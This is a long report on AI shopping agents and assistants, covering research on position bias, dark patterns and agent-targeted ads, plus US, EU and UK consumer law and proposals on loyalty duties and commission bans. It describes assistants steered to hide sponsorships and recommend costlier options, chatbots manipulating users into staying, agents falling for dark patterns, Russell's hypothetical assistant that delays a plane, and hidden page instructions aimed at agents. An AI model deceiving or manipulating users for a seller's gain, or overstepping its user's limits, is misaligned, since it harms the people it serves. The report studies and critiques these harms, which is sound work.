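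The sponsored slots in *CAVEAT* showed that position also sways GPT-5.6 Sol, even when the request is much more precise. Of the other kinds of steering, tested one at a time, biased ranking did the most damage, followed by late fees. The other five, including badges and claims of scarcity, each lowered the rate of best purchases by 10 percentage points or less. An exact request probably gives an agent less reason to rely on a badge, but it doesn't help if the agent never looks at the best product.

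Agents can also add priorities that the user never stated. In the same study, the researchers asked for a product that was best on two qualities, such as a light laptop with a long battery life, and varied only which quality they mentioned first. In 86 of 100 attempts, Sol bought the product that was best on the first quality among those it had inspected.

Order also matters when agents bargain with other agents. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents, and found that customers' agents tended to accept the first offer they received. In such a market, a business can win customers by replying quickly or appearing early in the search results, even if a later offer is better.

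### Sellers who write for machines

If an agent's choices are predictable, sellers have a reason to tailor their listings to it. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* describes an experiment in which a language model rewrote one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing any features. The rewrite made no significant difference in three quarters of cases, but in the rest it raised the product's share of purchases by up to 24 percentage points.

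Ethayarajh and Frey (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, looked for signs that real sellers were already doing something similar. They define a mecha-nudge as a change in how choices are presented that influences AI agents without making things worse for human readers. Like an ordinary nudge, it can help or harm the user. Stating a table's exact dimensions makes it easier for an agent to choose correctly, but adding flattering words that models respond to may only increase the seller's sales.

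The researchers studied more than six million listings on Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers. They measured, in bits, how much a listing's text helped a model predict whether an agent would select the product. One bit is the information needed to answer a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. After the release of ChatGPT, the average rose by 0.143 bits, over 40% of the largest possible increase.

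The timing suggests that sellers were responding to AI. *The Quiet Rewrite*, a summary of the research published by the researchers' own business school, Chicago Booth, reports that the measure rose after ChatGPT's launch, dipped, and rose again in 2024 when ChatGPT became able to search live listings. Art and collectibles, whose buyers may dislike AI involvement, showed almost no change. The information available to human readers fell slightly, but the drop was not statistically significant.

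These data are observational and don't prove that sellers meant to influence agents. Ethayarajh and Frey accept that many sellers may have copied successful listings. Sellers who used ChatGPT to write their descriptions might also have produced text that is easy for models to interpret, without thinking about agents. That would fit the result for art, since art sellers have more reason to avoid AI-written text. The effect on a user's agent may be the same whatever the seller intended.

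### Ads that reach only the agent

Agents increasingly get information from outside tools instead of web pages. Many use the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets an agent send a request, such as a product search, to another company's server. The reply goes to the model, so the user sees an ad or its label only if the model passes it on.

*Ads for Agents* measured how often this happens. In November 2026, the researchers contacted 101,363 openly accessible tool servers and found evidence of advertising on 579, or 0.57%. Of these, 226 returned ads when the researchers queried them. Advertising to agents is still rare, at least on open servers. But the count doesn't measure how many people use each server, and the study couldn't examine servers that require a login.

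The ads it did find were poorly labelled. Only 9.3% of 6,499 ads carried an explicit sponsorship label, and 42.2% showed none of the five signs of advertising the researchers checked for. About 65% of the links hid their destination, often behind a redirect on the server's own address. Many of these were affiliate links, which pay the server's operator a commission if the user buys. The product may still have been a good match, but the agent had no way to tell.

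Ordinary ad blockers would help very little, because a standard blocking list recognised only 4.5% of the ad links. In about half of the 226 cases, the server's operator had inserted the ads itself, so a labelling rule that covered only advertising networks would miss them. The researchers propose adding standard fields to every paid item that state who paid, why it appears and where the link goes. The user's software could then display these regardless of the model's output. This system would still rely on operators to declare their ads honestly, though auditors could compare the declarations with the links.

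### How small risks add up

An agent often visits several pages to complete a task, so even a low failure rate per page can matter. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of falling for a dark pattern on each of five pages, and the results are independent. Its chance of avoiding all five is 0.9^5, or about 59%, which leaves a 41% chance of at least one failure. To bring that down to 10%, the failure rate per page would have to be about 2%.

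Real failures are probably not independent. An agent that never notices preselected boxes will fail on every page that has one and may do well everywhere else. In the extreme case, where the agent either passes all five pages or fails all five, the chance of at least one failure stays at 10%, but the failures are worse.

Dark patterns can also make each other more effective. In one of Ersoy and colleagues' tests, BrowserUse ignored an ad asking for political donations when it was the only dark pattern on the site. It clicked "donate now" when three others, all windows covering part of the page, were also switched on. Adding up results from tests of single dark patterns may therefore underestimate the risk on a site that uses many.

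### Do warnings and checklists help?

The easiest defence is to warn the agent, but this doesn't work very well. Ersoy and colleagues tried increasingly detailed warnings in two scenarios. Even when they described the particular dark pattern and how to avoid it, the pattern worked 43% of the time, compared with about 63% without a warning. Real users could rarely give such a specific warning, because they would have to know about the dark pattern in advance.

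Cuvin and colleagues found that giving agents definitions and examples of dark patterns reduced the patterns' effectiveness by an average of 12%. Having a second model inspect each page and point out the suspicious element reduced it by 28.6%. The agents also completed 58.3% of their tasks, compared with 23.4% without any defence. But some agents went along with a dark pattern even after being warned about it, and a second model adds cost and delay to every page.

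Shi, Fang and Chen gave agents a checklist of rules that included checking the basket for unrequested items and comparing the total with the item prices, shipping and taxes, but GPT-5.1 still missed the inflated totals. Ordinary software can add up a basket reliably, so it would make more sense to build the check into the agent's software than to rely on the model to do it. Strict rules also cause false alarms, since an agent that stops at every unexpected charge will stop at legitimate ones, such as a refundable deposit.

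In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, telling a model to ignore a product's position made little difference. Adding an instruction to prioritise price weakened the effect of the "Overall Pick" badge, but some of the position bias remained. Users can therefore protect themselves a little by saying what matters most to them, but they can't easily stop an agent from favouring whatever comes first by telling it not to.

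The most effective defence in these studies changed how the agent makes the whole decision. *CAVEAT* introduces software that makes an agent establish exactly what the user wants before browsing and check its choice before buying. With this software, GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker model than Sol, made the best purchase 66.7% of the time, up from 11.7%. In the shop with 88 pages of results, Sol's rate rose from zero to 80%. Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model, reached only 4.2% with the software, and 22.9% after further training, so the method needs a capable model. It also probably takes more time and computing, because the agent has to keep looking after it has found something acceptable.

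### When should the agent ask?

An agent can also ask the user to confirm before it spends her money. Asking every time would protect her more but use up some of the attention the agent was supposed to save. Suppose a confirmation takes her a minute, which costs her 40 cents if she values her time at $24 an hour. If there is a 10% chance that the basket contains an unwanted $15 item, and she would notice it half the time, the confirmation saves her 75 cents on average, which is more than it costs. If the chance is only 2%, it saves her 15 cents, which is less than the 40 cents it costs.

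It would therefore be better for the agent to ask only when something is doubtful. In *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), a second, cheaper model checks whether the product information settles the shopper's stated concern. If it doesn't, the software lets the agent go no further than asking for confirmation. The second model doesn't receive the user's standing instructions, so a general wish not to be disturbed can't affect its assessment of the evidence. But it can't catch a problem that is missing from the information it receives.

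A confirmation's value also depends on what it shows the user. If the agent missed a preselected insurance policy, its order summary will probably omit it, and the user will approve the purchase without knowing about the policy. The confirmation should show the shop's own itemised basket, the full total and any recurring charges. The user might still overlook something, since people in Guo and colleagues' study avoided preselected options less than half the time. But a short list of charges should be easier to check than a busy web page.

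The tests show little about how much it helps for agents to ask users for confirmation. In that study, OpenAI's agent often asked for permission before acting, and the researchers had another model answer "yes" so that the task could continue. A careful user might have refused some of those requests, though a user in the habit of approving them would have answered much as the model did.

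## What does the law already require?

Consumer law in the United States, the European Union and Britain applies to AI assistants much as it does to websites and sales staff. It forbids companies from deceiving people and, increasingly, from obstructing them. With a few exceptions, it doesn't require commercial advice to be good for the person who gets it.

The flight experiment makes a useful test case. Suppose a traveller asks a booking site's assistant for a flight to Mumbai, and it recommends one at $1,350. Everything it says about that flight is true, but it doesn't mention that the airline sponsors the site or that another airline has a comparable flight for $600.

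### Hidden sponsorship in American law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably, on a point that affects their decision. Leaving out information can also be deceptive. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that people can't reasonably avoid, and if its benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh that harm.

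The FTC's 2022 report *Bringing Dark Patterns to Light* classifies comparison sites as deceptive if they claim to be neutral but rank companies by what they pay. LendEDU, which compared student loans and other financial products, had already agreed in 2020 to pay $350,000 over FTC allegations that it sold places in rankings it advertised as objective. In a 2023 blog post, FTC lawyer Michael Atleson applied the same reasoning to chatbots, writing that people should know if a reply steers them to a product because of a commercial relationship. Staff posts aren't legally binding and the agency's leadership has since changed, but the legal test he relied on is decades old.

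The FTC would therefore have a good case against the booking site. A reasonable traveller would take the recommendation as the site's honest view and would want to know who was paying. The case would be stronger if the site had advertised its assistant as impartial, as LendEDU did with its rankings. Unfairness would be harder to prove, because the site could argue that the traveller only had to look at another website. The Department of Transportation also regulates flights. In 2016 it adopted a rule against undisclosed bias in online displays of several airlines' fares, though it's unclear whether an assistant's recommendation of a single flight counts as such a display.

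An FTC win might not cost the site much. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of section 5 of the FTC Act, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision took away its quickest way to get refunds for consumers. It can order the site to stop, then seek penalties if the site disobeys. The traveller can't sue under the Act herself, but many state consumer laws would let her.

Section 5 gives the FTC good grounds to require disclosure, but much weaker grounds to require a better deal for customers. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Proposal Would Require Retailers to be Transparent About Personalized Pricing* (2026) reports on a draft policy from August, which says a company could be breaking the Act if it secretly sets prices according to what it thinks each customer will pay. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency has no power to ban such pricing in all circumstances, so the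 draft asks companies to disclose the practice and the types of data behind it.

### Hidden sponsorship in European law

The EU's main rule is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. It covers any company that targets consumers in the EU, wherever the company is based, according to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal that would replace the directive. The directive bans misleading and aggressive practices in general, and blacklists specific practices as unfair in all circumstances.

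Since 2022 the blacklist has included showing search results without clearly disclosing any payment for a higher place. The directive defines ranking as the prominence a company gives to products, whatever technology it uses, which seems broad enough to cover an assistant that names one flight first. A larger commission in exchange for prominence counts as payment. Even if a court decided that a question to a chatbot isn't a search query, the general rules would still require the company to disclose a commercial purpose that isn't obvious from the context.

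The European case is stronger than the American one. If the blacklist applies, an authority doesn't have to show that the sponsorship would have changed the traveller's mind. EU law also requires member states to give consumers harmed by unfair practices access to remedies such as compensation.

### Manipulation without a lie

Some designs steer people without hiding a payment. Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to decide freely. But it covers only online platforms, which are services that store what users provide and distribute it to the public, and a private conversation with an assistant doesn't obviously fit that definition. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that Article 25 also excludes practices already covered by the 2005 directive or by data protection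 law, so the directive would still govern the flight case.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, covers assistants. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, but only where this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Overpaying by $750 for one flight probably doesn't meet that threshold. Talking a desperate borrower into a payday loan comes closer, particularly because Article 5 also bans exploiting someone's age, disability or economic situation, subject to the same threshold. A technique can be banned for its effect even if nobody intended it, so a company might be liable if its model learned to manipulate people by accident.

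Preselected extras are easier to deal with. In the phone-plan example, the deceptive assistant added insurance unless the customer objected. Since 2014, EU consumers have been entitled to a refund of extras that a seller added by default. But that rule wouldn't cover the recommendation of the $30 plan, which cost her far more.

The European Commission proposed its Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. Article 10 would extend the ban on manipulative interfaces from platforms to every business that sells to consumers online. The Act's blacklist would have 62 entries, ten of them dark patterns, according to CIOtrends' *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*. GALA's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) lists false claims of popularity, preselected options and difficult cancellation among the ten. The Commission could add more without new legislation. The European Parliament and the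 member states' governments still have to agree on the text, which would apply 12 months after entering into force.

The table gives a likely outcome for the Mumbai flight under each rule, first as described and then with a clear statement that the airline is a sponsor.

| Rule | Sponsorship hidden | Sponsorship disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Section 5 of the FTC Act | Probably deceptive | Probably lawful |
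| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Almost certainly unfair | Probably lawful |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Probably doesn't apply | Probably doesn't apply |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Harm probably too small | Harm probably too small |
| Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | Unlawful | Probably lawful, but an agent would have to ask before booking |

The traveller pays $750 too much in both columns. Disclosure might lead her to look elsewhere, but labels had little effect on shoppers' choices in the ebook experiment.

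The assistant has more room to steer her lawfully when her request is vague. If she had asked for the cheapest flight, an assistant that answered with the $1,350 one would have made a false statement, which both American and European law treat much more strictly than enthusiasm about a decent flight.

### Cancelling a subscription

American law on cancellation focuses on the "negative option", which Rijo (2026), in *Explaining negative option billing*, defines as a sales term that treats a customer's silence as agreement to pay. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA) requires companies that sell this way online to disclose the important terms before taking payment details, get the customer's informed consent, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. The FTC can seek fines for a first violation of ROSCA, which helps explain the size of Amazon's settlement. The agency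 therefore has stronger enforcement powers against a company that makes leaving difficult than against one that gives bad advice.

ROSCA doesn't define "simple". The FTC tried to in 2024 with its click-to-cancel rule, which would have required cancelling to be at least as easy as joining. A company couldn't have made customers deal with a chatbot to cancel unless they had joined through one. A federal appeals court annulled the rule on 8 July 2025, days before it was due to take full effect. The court objected on procedural grounds because the FTC had not done a required preliminary analysis, as SlashGear's *Why 'Click-To-Cancel' Rules Are Popping Up Across The US* explains. The decision restored a 1973 rule that covers only book-of-the-month-style plans, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding*.

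On 11 March 2026 the FTC started again by requesting public comments. Regulatory Oversight (2026) notes that the FTC offered no draft text and asked whether a new rule was needed at all. To adopt a replacement, the FTC would still have to formally propose one and take another round of comments. New York City has its own rule, in force since 1 October 2026, which requires cancelling to mirror signing up. City officials estimate that it could save residents up to $162.5 million a year.

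Since 19 June 2026, businesses that sell online in the EU have had to provide a withdrawal button, which lets customers withdraw from a contract without giving a reason within a set period, usually 14 days. The button doesn't help customers who want to end a contract later, such as after paying for a year. The Digital Fairness Act would add a "terminate the contract here" function for them, according to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026).

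The proposal would also change what happens after a free trial. A customer would owe nothing unless she had received a reminder and expressly agreed to pay. By default, the trial would end instead of renewing, so a customer who forgot about it would not be charged.

Britain is going less far. Its new subscription rules will require clear information before sign-up, reminders before renewal, better rights to cancel and a 14-day cooling-off period when a contract renews automatically, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act subscription contracts regime* (2026). In August the government moved the start date from spring 2027 to January, according to TLT's *DMCC Act subscription contracts regime brought forward by the PM*. Carson McDowell (2026) noted in September that ministers still had to make further regulations on details such as how customers cancel.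 Customers who ignore the reminder will keep paying, though the cooling-off period gives them another chance to notice.

### Companion chatbots

Two American states have laws aimed at chatbots that act as companions. New York's took effect in November 2025. It requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind all users that they aren't talking to a person, at the start and at least every three hours in a long conversation. California's SB 243 followed in January 2026. It has a similar requirement on suicide, and companies must send users they know to be minors a reminder every three hours to take a break. People harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

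These laws deal mainly with suicide, sexual content shown to children and confusion about whether the chatbot is human. They do little about designs that hold attention. An earlier version of SB 243 would have restricted unpredictable rewards and other ways of encouraging heavier use, but legislators removed that part. Manipulative goodbyes like those De Freitas and colleagues tested work within a minute or two, so a reminder every three hours wouldn't interfere with them.

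In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they test their companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. It used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone. The answers could reveal which signals companies use to train and select their models, information that outside researchers can't get.

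Europe may end up with the more direct rule. The 2005 directive protects consumers' "transactional decisions", a term that suggests buying something. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would confirm that continuing to use a service counts as one (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). A reply that manipulates people into staying could then be an unfair practice even if they spend nothing. Article 17 of the proposal would also let users switch off certain features of products that encourage compulsive use. William Fry reads these features as including persistent prompts to keep talking from companion chatbots and general assistants alike.

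The weakness is that users would have to find the switch, and those whom a chatbot keeps most engaged may be the least inclined to turn the feature off. The companies would lose more if the feature were off by default.

### Agents that buy things

In March 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, whose central point is that a business is responsible if an agent it uses does something illegal. A booking site therefore couldn't blame its assistant for hiding a sponsorship. The CMA can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, as Ashurst's *Free agent?* explains, and it doesn't need to go to court first. The flight case would thus be considerably more expensive for the site in Britain than in the United States.

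The CMA also published research on agents that work for consumers, including what happens if such an agent puts commercial incentives ahead of its user, according to Bristows' *AI agents are starting to act for consumers*. The most specific answer so far is in Article 26 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act. On first use, the user would have to choose whether to approve every purchase, approve only some kinds, such as those above a certain price, or let the agent buy freely. But if the agent's provider receives payment for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the seller, the agent would have to disclose this and get the user's approval regardless of the setting. The legal scholar Christoph Busch, whose work the Commission drew on, sees this as a way to stop agents from becoming "double agents", according to CIOtrends.

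The clause falls short of a duty of loyalty, though William Fry calls it one written as a product specification. A loyal agent would book the $600 flight, but an agent that complied with the clause could propose the $1,350 flight, mention the commission and wait for the user's approval. If the proposal didn't show the cheaper flight, she would be approving the purchase without the fact she most needed.

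The clause might do more by changing business models. An agent funded by subscriptions could work through a shopping list while its user slept, but one funded by commissions would have to keep stopping to ask her. Since convenience is the main reason to have an agent, providers that take no money from sellers would gain an advantage. But users might get used to saying yes, which would shrink that advantage.

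Lawyers have found uncertainties in the draft. CIOtrends reports that Bristows, a law firm, asks whether a commission paid only after a completed sale counts as a payment for proposing a contract. Most affiliate fees are paid this way, though the draft's wording on conflicts of interest might cover them anyway. A shop that runs its own agent has an interest in selling its products, so on a strict reading the agent could never buy from the shop's catalogue without asking.

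The draft also does little to protect AI agents from sellers who mislead them. Article 10 protects consumers from manipulative interfaces, but it isn't clear whether it would cover instructions hidden on a page for an agent to read. The draft also wouldn't require shops to give their customers' agents access, which is what Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over.

### The case that existing law is enough

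The oldest rules, section 5 and the 2005 directive, are broad on purpose. Neither depends on a particular technology, so both already cover an assistant that hides a sponsor. TLT reports that the CMA considers consumer law already capable of dealing with the risks from AI agents. On this view, the problem is enforcement, and a new statute wouldn't provide more investigators. According to Steptoe (2026), Ferguson told Congress in 2025 that the FTC protects people best by taking offenders to court instead of spending years writing and defending a rule. The click-to-cancel rule's fate supports him, since the FTC got $2.5 billion from Amazon without it.

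A 2023 review of influencers provides some evidence for this view. European authorities checked 576 influencers and found that 97% had published commercial content but only one in five consistently disclosed it as advertising. The directive already required this disclosure, as William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act In Focus* (2026) points out.

### The case that it is not

The same figures can support the opposite conclusion. Influencers post in public, where any official can see a missing label, and most still didn't comply. An assistant gives its advice in private and words it differently each time, so an authority would have far more trouble noticing a violation and would probably need the assistant's instructions to prove one. Article 34 of the Digital Fairness Act would let courts and authorities order a company to hand over evidence of how an online practice works. Article 36 would let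 a business held liable recover money from partners who contributed to the violation, so a booking site might recover part of what it owes from the company that built the model. That would give model providers a financial reason to care about how deployers use their models.

According to the European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act*, the European Commission's 2024 review of consumer law found that the main directives were still needed but had only partly achieved their aims. The new proposal also leaves gaps. The preferred option in its impact assessment included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but the draft omits it, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. The draft's narrower rules cover minors and sensitive data, such as health information. If an assistant learned from a user's habits that she never compares prices, it could still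 use that to choose its recommendations, as long as doing so didn't deceive or manipulate her.

Better enforcement of existing rules would deal with most hidden payments and obstructed cancellations, and is probably the quickest improvement. It wouldn't do much about advice that is honest and labelled but still worse for the user. In the earlier model, even a designer who weighed the user's and the provider's interests equally picked an option that was slightly worse for the user and paid the provider more. If the provider discloses its commission and describes that option accurately, it has probably broken no law in the US or Europe.

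The exceptions are mostly in finance. Investment advisers in the United States must put their clients' interests first, and people who sell insurance in the EU must act in their customers' best interests. Legislators imposed these duties because customers found the products hard to judge and had to rely on someone who might be earning a commission. Many people who ask an AI assistant which flight to book are in the same position, but neither American nor EU law gives them comparable protection.

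## Which structural safeguards would change the provider's incentives?

Finance also has rules about how advisers earn their money. In Britain, for example, they can no longer take commissions from the companies whose funds they recommend. Such rules go further than most consumer law because they restrict what an adviser may gain from the advice. Several proposals would do something similar for AI assistants. They change different incentives, and each has drawbacks and loopholes.

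### Making loyalty a legal duty

A fiduciary is someone the law requires to act in another person's interests, as a lawyer must for a client. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) points out that fiduciary duty does not currently extend to conversational AI. The best-known proposal for a similar duty online predates ChatGPT. In *Free Speech in the Algorithmic Society*, Balkin (2018) argues that search engines and social media platforms resemble doctors and lawyers because they learn a great deal about people who can't monitor them and have to trust them. He calls such companies "information fiduciaries".

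Balkin would ask less of online services than of a doctor, because many of them fund themselves by making money from personal data and people don't expect a search engine to look out for their health. The services' central obligation would be not to act like "con artists", who win people's trust to get information and then work against them. A booking site that hid its sponsor might fail even this test, while an assistant that steered its user to a decent but slightly worse product could well pass.

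Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) set a higher standard in *AI loyalty*. They call an assistant loyal to the degree that its designers minimise conflicts of interest, make any that remain obvious, and put the user first. They say users or auditors should be able to see what the system optimises, and users should preferably be able to adjust it, for example by giving privacy more weight than price. They don't think disclosure is enough, because companies would bury the notices in terms that nobody reads or, if the law prevented that, show so many that people would dismiss them.

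In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) argues that a fiduciary duty might fit AI assistants in particular, because a company that designs an assistant to seem attentive and concerned for its user has in effect undertaken to act for her, even if its terms of service deny it. The duty falls on whoever has control, so a provider would be responsible for how it trains the model and a deployer for whatever it can change.

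On Lange's account, a company breaches the duty by letting its own interest shape its judgment, even if the user comes to no harm. A trustee who puts trust money into a business she profits from has done wrong even if the investment succeeds. This standard would make enforcement easier. A regulator wouldn't have to prove that the traveller to Mumbai lost $750, which could be difficult if she liked the flight. Records showing that the sponsorship had influenced the recommendation would be enough.

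But Lange limits his account to assistants that people use over a long period. That would include a general-purpose assistant that someone has relied on for months, but probably not a chat window that a traveller opens once to book a flight. Yet the flight tests suggest that a deployer can make an assistant steer such travellers with a single paragraph of instructions.

### Treating the assistant as an agent

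Agency law, the rules on people who act for others, may suit one-off purchases better. *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* (Owens and Law, 2026) compares a shopping assistant to a real estate agent, who can't represent both a seller who wants the highest price and a buyer who wants the lowest. Owens and Law would require the assistant to find the cheapest flight that meets the traveller's criteria, regardless of who offers a kickback. Companies might object that AI is too complex for anyone to guarantee its loyalty, but Owens and Law reply that this would be a reason not to release the AI agents.

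Their evidence that existing assistants are disloyal is weaker. Walmart's chief executive told investors that shoppers who used Sparky, the company's assistant, spent about 35% more than those who didn't. But someone planning a large party is more likely to ask for help than someone buying milk, so Sparky may not have caused much of the difference.

It is also unclear how far loyalty should go. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that a developer can interfere with loyalty by imposing its own idea of harmlessness on the user, and that agents should be loyal except where this would break the law. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a user accidentally arranges two dinners for the same evening, one with his wife and one with the secretary-general, and his assistant solves the problem by delaying the secretary-general's plane. Aguirre and colleagues reply that true loyalty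 includes the user's own concern for other people, and they would add some hard limits for advanced systems. A narrower duty would be enough to deal with commercial steering. It could forbid companies to profit from worse advice but leave their safety rules alone.

### Can a company serve both users and shareholders?

Khan and Pozen's *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) is the most prominent case against Balkin's proposal. Facebook's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, and what is good for users is often bad for shareholders. As long as advertisers are Facebook's only paying customers, Khan and Pozen argue, it has little economic reason to put users first. They doubt that it could do so without giving up targeted advertising, a step Balkin doesn't propose. They also fear that a fiduciary law would make legislators complacent about the power of large platforms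 and lead them to abandon stronger measures.

In *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, Tuch (2020) replies that the legal conflict is illusory. Directors must run a company within the law, and under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, they can be liable if they intentionally make it violate its legal obligations, even to increase profits. A duty to users would therefore limit the pursuit of profit much as a pollution law does. Tuch adds that financial companies already owe similar duties to their clients, and that nobody in that industry has suggested weakening them for shareholders' sake.

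Tuch seems to be right about the law, but a duty of loyalty doesn't remove the provider's financial incentive to steer users. In the earlier model, the provider gained 20 units, treated here as dollars, by giving a user option B instead of option A. If a regulator has a 1% chance of proving a breach, the penalty must exceed $2,000 per user to make steering unprofitable. With option C, the provider gains $15, but the user loses $10 and the breach is much harder to prove. If the chance of proving it is 0.1%, the penalty would have to exceed $15,000. Few courts would impose that for a $10 loss, so a duty of loyalty needs either better detection or a smaller gain from steering.

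Khan and Pozen's criticisms fit AI assistants less well than they fit Facebook. Khan and Pozen object that Facebook provides a communications network, not individual judgments like those of doctors and lawyers, but AI assistants do give individual advice. The objection about the business model is also weaker when users pay for the assistant, though it still applies to free assistants that depend on advertising.

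### A European attempt at detailed rules

In April 2025 the European Law Institute, which drafts model laws, adopted rules for digital assistants that help consumers make contracts. Christoph Busch, whose work the European Commission drew on for its proposed Digital Fairness Act, co-led the project.

*ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), the institute's account of a launch event, describes several of the rules. Under Article 6, a supplier must let consumers confirm or object to the assistant's contracts, or opt out entirely. Articles 12 and 15 cover conflicts of interest and the supplier's duty to warn users about sellers it knows to be a problem. Article 22 limits the consumer's responsibility when an assistant departs from what she could reasonably expect.

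Article 22 could change incentives a good deal, because someone else may have to pay for an absurd purchase. That might be a shop that did nothing wrong, and Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, raised the question of fairness to traders at the event. She and Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, also worried that some of the rules could discourage innovation. The European Law Institute scaled businesses' obligations to their size, which should help small suppliers. The rules have no legal force unless legislators adopt them or companies write them into their contracts.

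### Banning commissions

A ban on commissions is cruder than a duty of loyalty but easier to enforce, because an airline's payment to a booking site leaves an invoice, while there may be no evidence that the site's assistant described the airline's flight a little too favorably. As in the earlier model, a provider that earns the same from every option also has no reason to recommend a worse one.

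Financial advice is the best test case. Egan, Ge and Tang (2022), in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, studied American sales of variable annuities, retirement products that combine investment with insurance. Insurers paid brokers commissions ranging from zero to more than 10% of the customer's investment, and paid more for selling inferior products. Sales were roughly five times as sensitive to brokers' financial interests as to customers'. In 2016 the Department of Labor moved to make brokers fiduciaries for retirement accounts. Sales of high-expense annuities then fell by 52%, partly because insurers made more low-expense ones available.

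A federal appeals court struck down the rule in 2018, so the study can't show how brokers would have behaved under it in the long term. But the prospect of a duty was enough to change both the products insurers offered and the ones brokers sold. A similar rule for assistants might lead sellers to cut prices instead of bidding for recommendations.

Since the end of 2012, Britain has barred advisers from taking commission on new investment advice to ordinary customers, who must agree a fee with the adviser instead. The consultancy Europe Economics found in a 2014 review that sales had shifted away from products that used to pay high commissions.

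The main worry about the British ban on commissions is that poorer people lose access to advice. Suppose advising a client costs £600 and commissions are 3%. A client with £10,000 brings in £300 and one with £100,000 brings in £3,000, so the richer client subsidises the poorer one. Without commissions, the poorer client must pay 6% of her savings for advice and may sensibly go without. In 2016 the Financial Advice Market Review, by the Treasury and the financial regulator, reported that the share of advice firms asking clients to have more than £100,000 had risen from about 13% in 2013 to 32% in 2015. The ban may not explain the whole increase, because the same reforms also required advisers to obtain higher qualifications.

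Advice from an AI assistant costs much less to provide than advice from a human, who has to spend hours on each client. A provider that lost its commissions could charge a small fee or show ads separately from the advice, so a ban on commissions ought to exclude fewer people than it did in British finance. Even a small fee would deter some users.

If commissions were banned, companies would look for other ways to pay the provider. A seller could buy "marketing support" from the provider or send it a year-end bonus, so the ban would have to cover anything of value that depends on recommendations. A shop with its own assistant doesn't need commissions, because it keeps the profit on what it sells. The law could treat that assistant as a salesperson and stop the shop from presenting it as an independent adviser.

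A milder rule would allow one flat fee for every order, regardless of product or seller. The booking site would then have no reason to prefer the $1,350 flight to the $600 one, but it would still gain by encouraging people to travel.

### What would separate ads from answers?

Ads kept separate from an assistant's answers can fund free access without letting sellers influence the advice, as long as the separation is real. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* distinguishes four levels of commercial influence on an assistant: naming a product, framing a subject, redirecting what the user does next, and shaping the user's preferences over time. Putting ads in a labelled box mainly addresses the first level. If someone asks how to sleep better, an assistant could avoid mentioning any brand and still suggest only things they would have to buy.

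Companies also draw the visible boundary between ads and answers in different places. According to Google's documentation in May 2026, ads could appear above and below its AI Overviews and, in some markets, within them as separate, labelled units. Researchers have gone further by designing auctions in which advertisers bid to influence a reply token by token, although no company had publicly documented using one by then.

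A real barrier would cover at least the following:

- **Training.** The provider keeps ad clicks, sales and advertisers' payments out of the data it uses to train the model or choose between versions.
- **Ranking.** The software that finds and orders products for an answer has no access to information about who advertises.
- **Conversation.** The ad system can react to the topic but can't add instructions, prompt follow-up questions or write to the assistant's memory.
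- **Staff targets.** Nobody who shapes the answers has a bonus or promotion that depends on advertising revenue.

Lange recommends a similar division between the teams responsible for engagement and those that design what users experience, along with independent reviews and records of why the company made each decision. He doubts this will always be enough. A financial adviser's commission is separate from her advice, but when a company trains a model to keep users, its commercial interest becomes part of how the model responds, and separating the teams won't undo that training. Lange's general rule is that a company must eliminate a conflict if it can, neutralise it if it can't, and stop the activity if it can do neither.

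Outsiders could test part of the barrier between advertising and recommendations by asking an assistant the same questions before and after a seller starts advertising. Suppose the assistant recommends a mattress brand in 30% of its replies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40%, at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, a tester needs about 350 replies from before and 350 from after. Detecting a rise to 33% takes about 3,800 from each period. A regulator could afford that, but it would also have to track similar brands that didn't advertise, because a model update or better reviews for the mattress could cause the same rise.

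An auditor inside the company could measure the effect of advertising by running the same system with and without the commercial influence. The effect is the chance that the assistant recommends a product with the influence present, minus the chance without it. If advertising data was used to train the model, the auditor can make this comparison only if the company has a version trained without that data. Comparing free accounts with ad-free paid accounts would be quicker, but it would miss any bias that affected both.

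### What are companies' own rules worth?

Some providers have written rules against commercial steering by their own models. In late 2025 versions of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI tells them not to pursue revenue or upselling for OpenAI as a goal in itself. It also tells them to avoid flattery and to support users' connections with other people.

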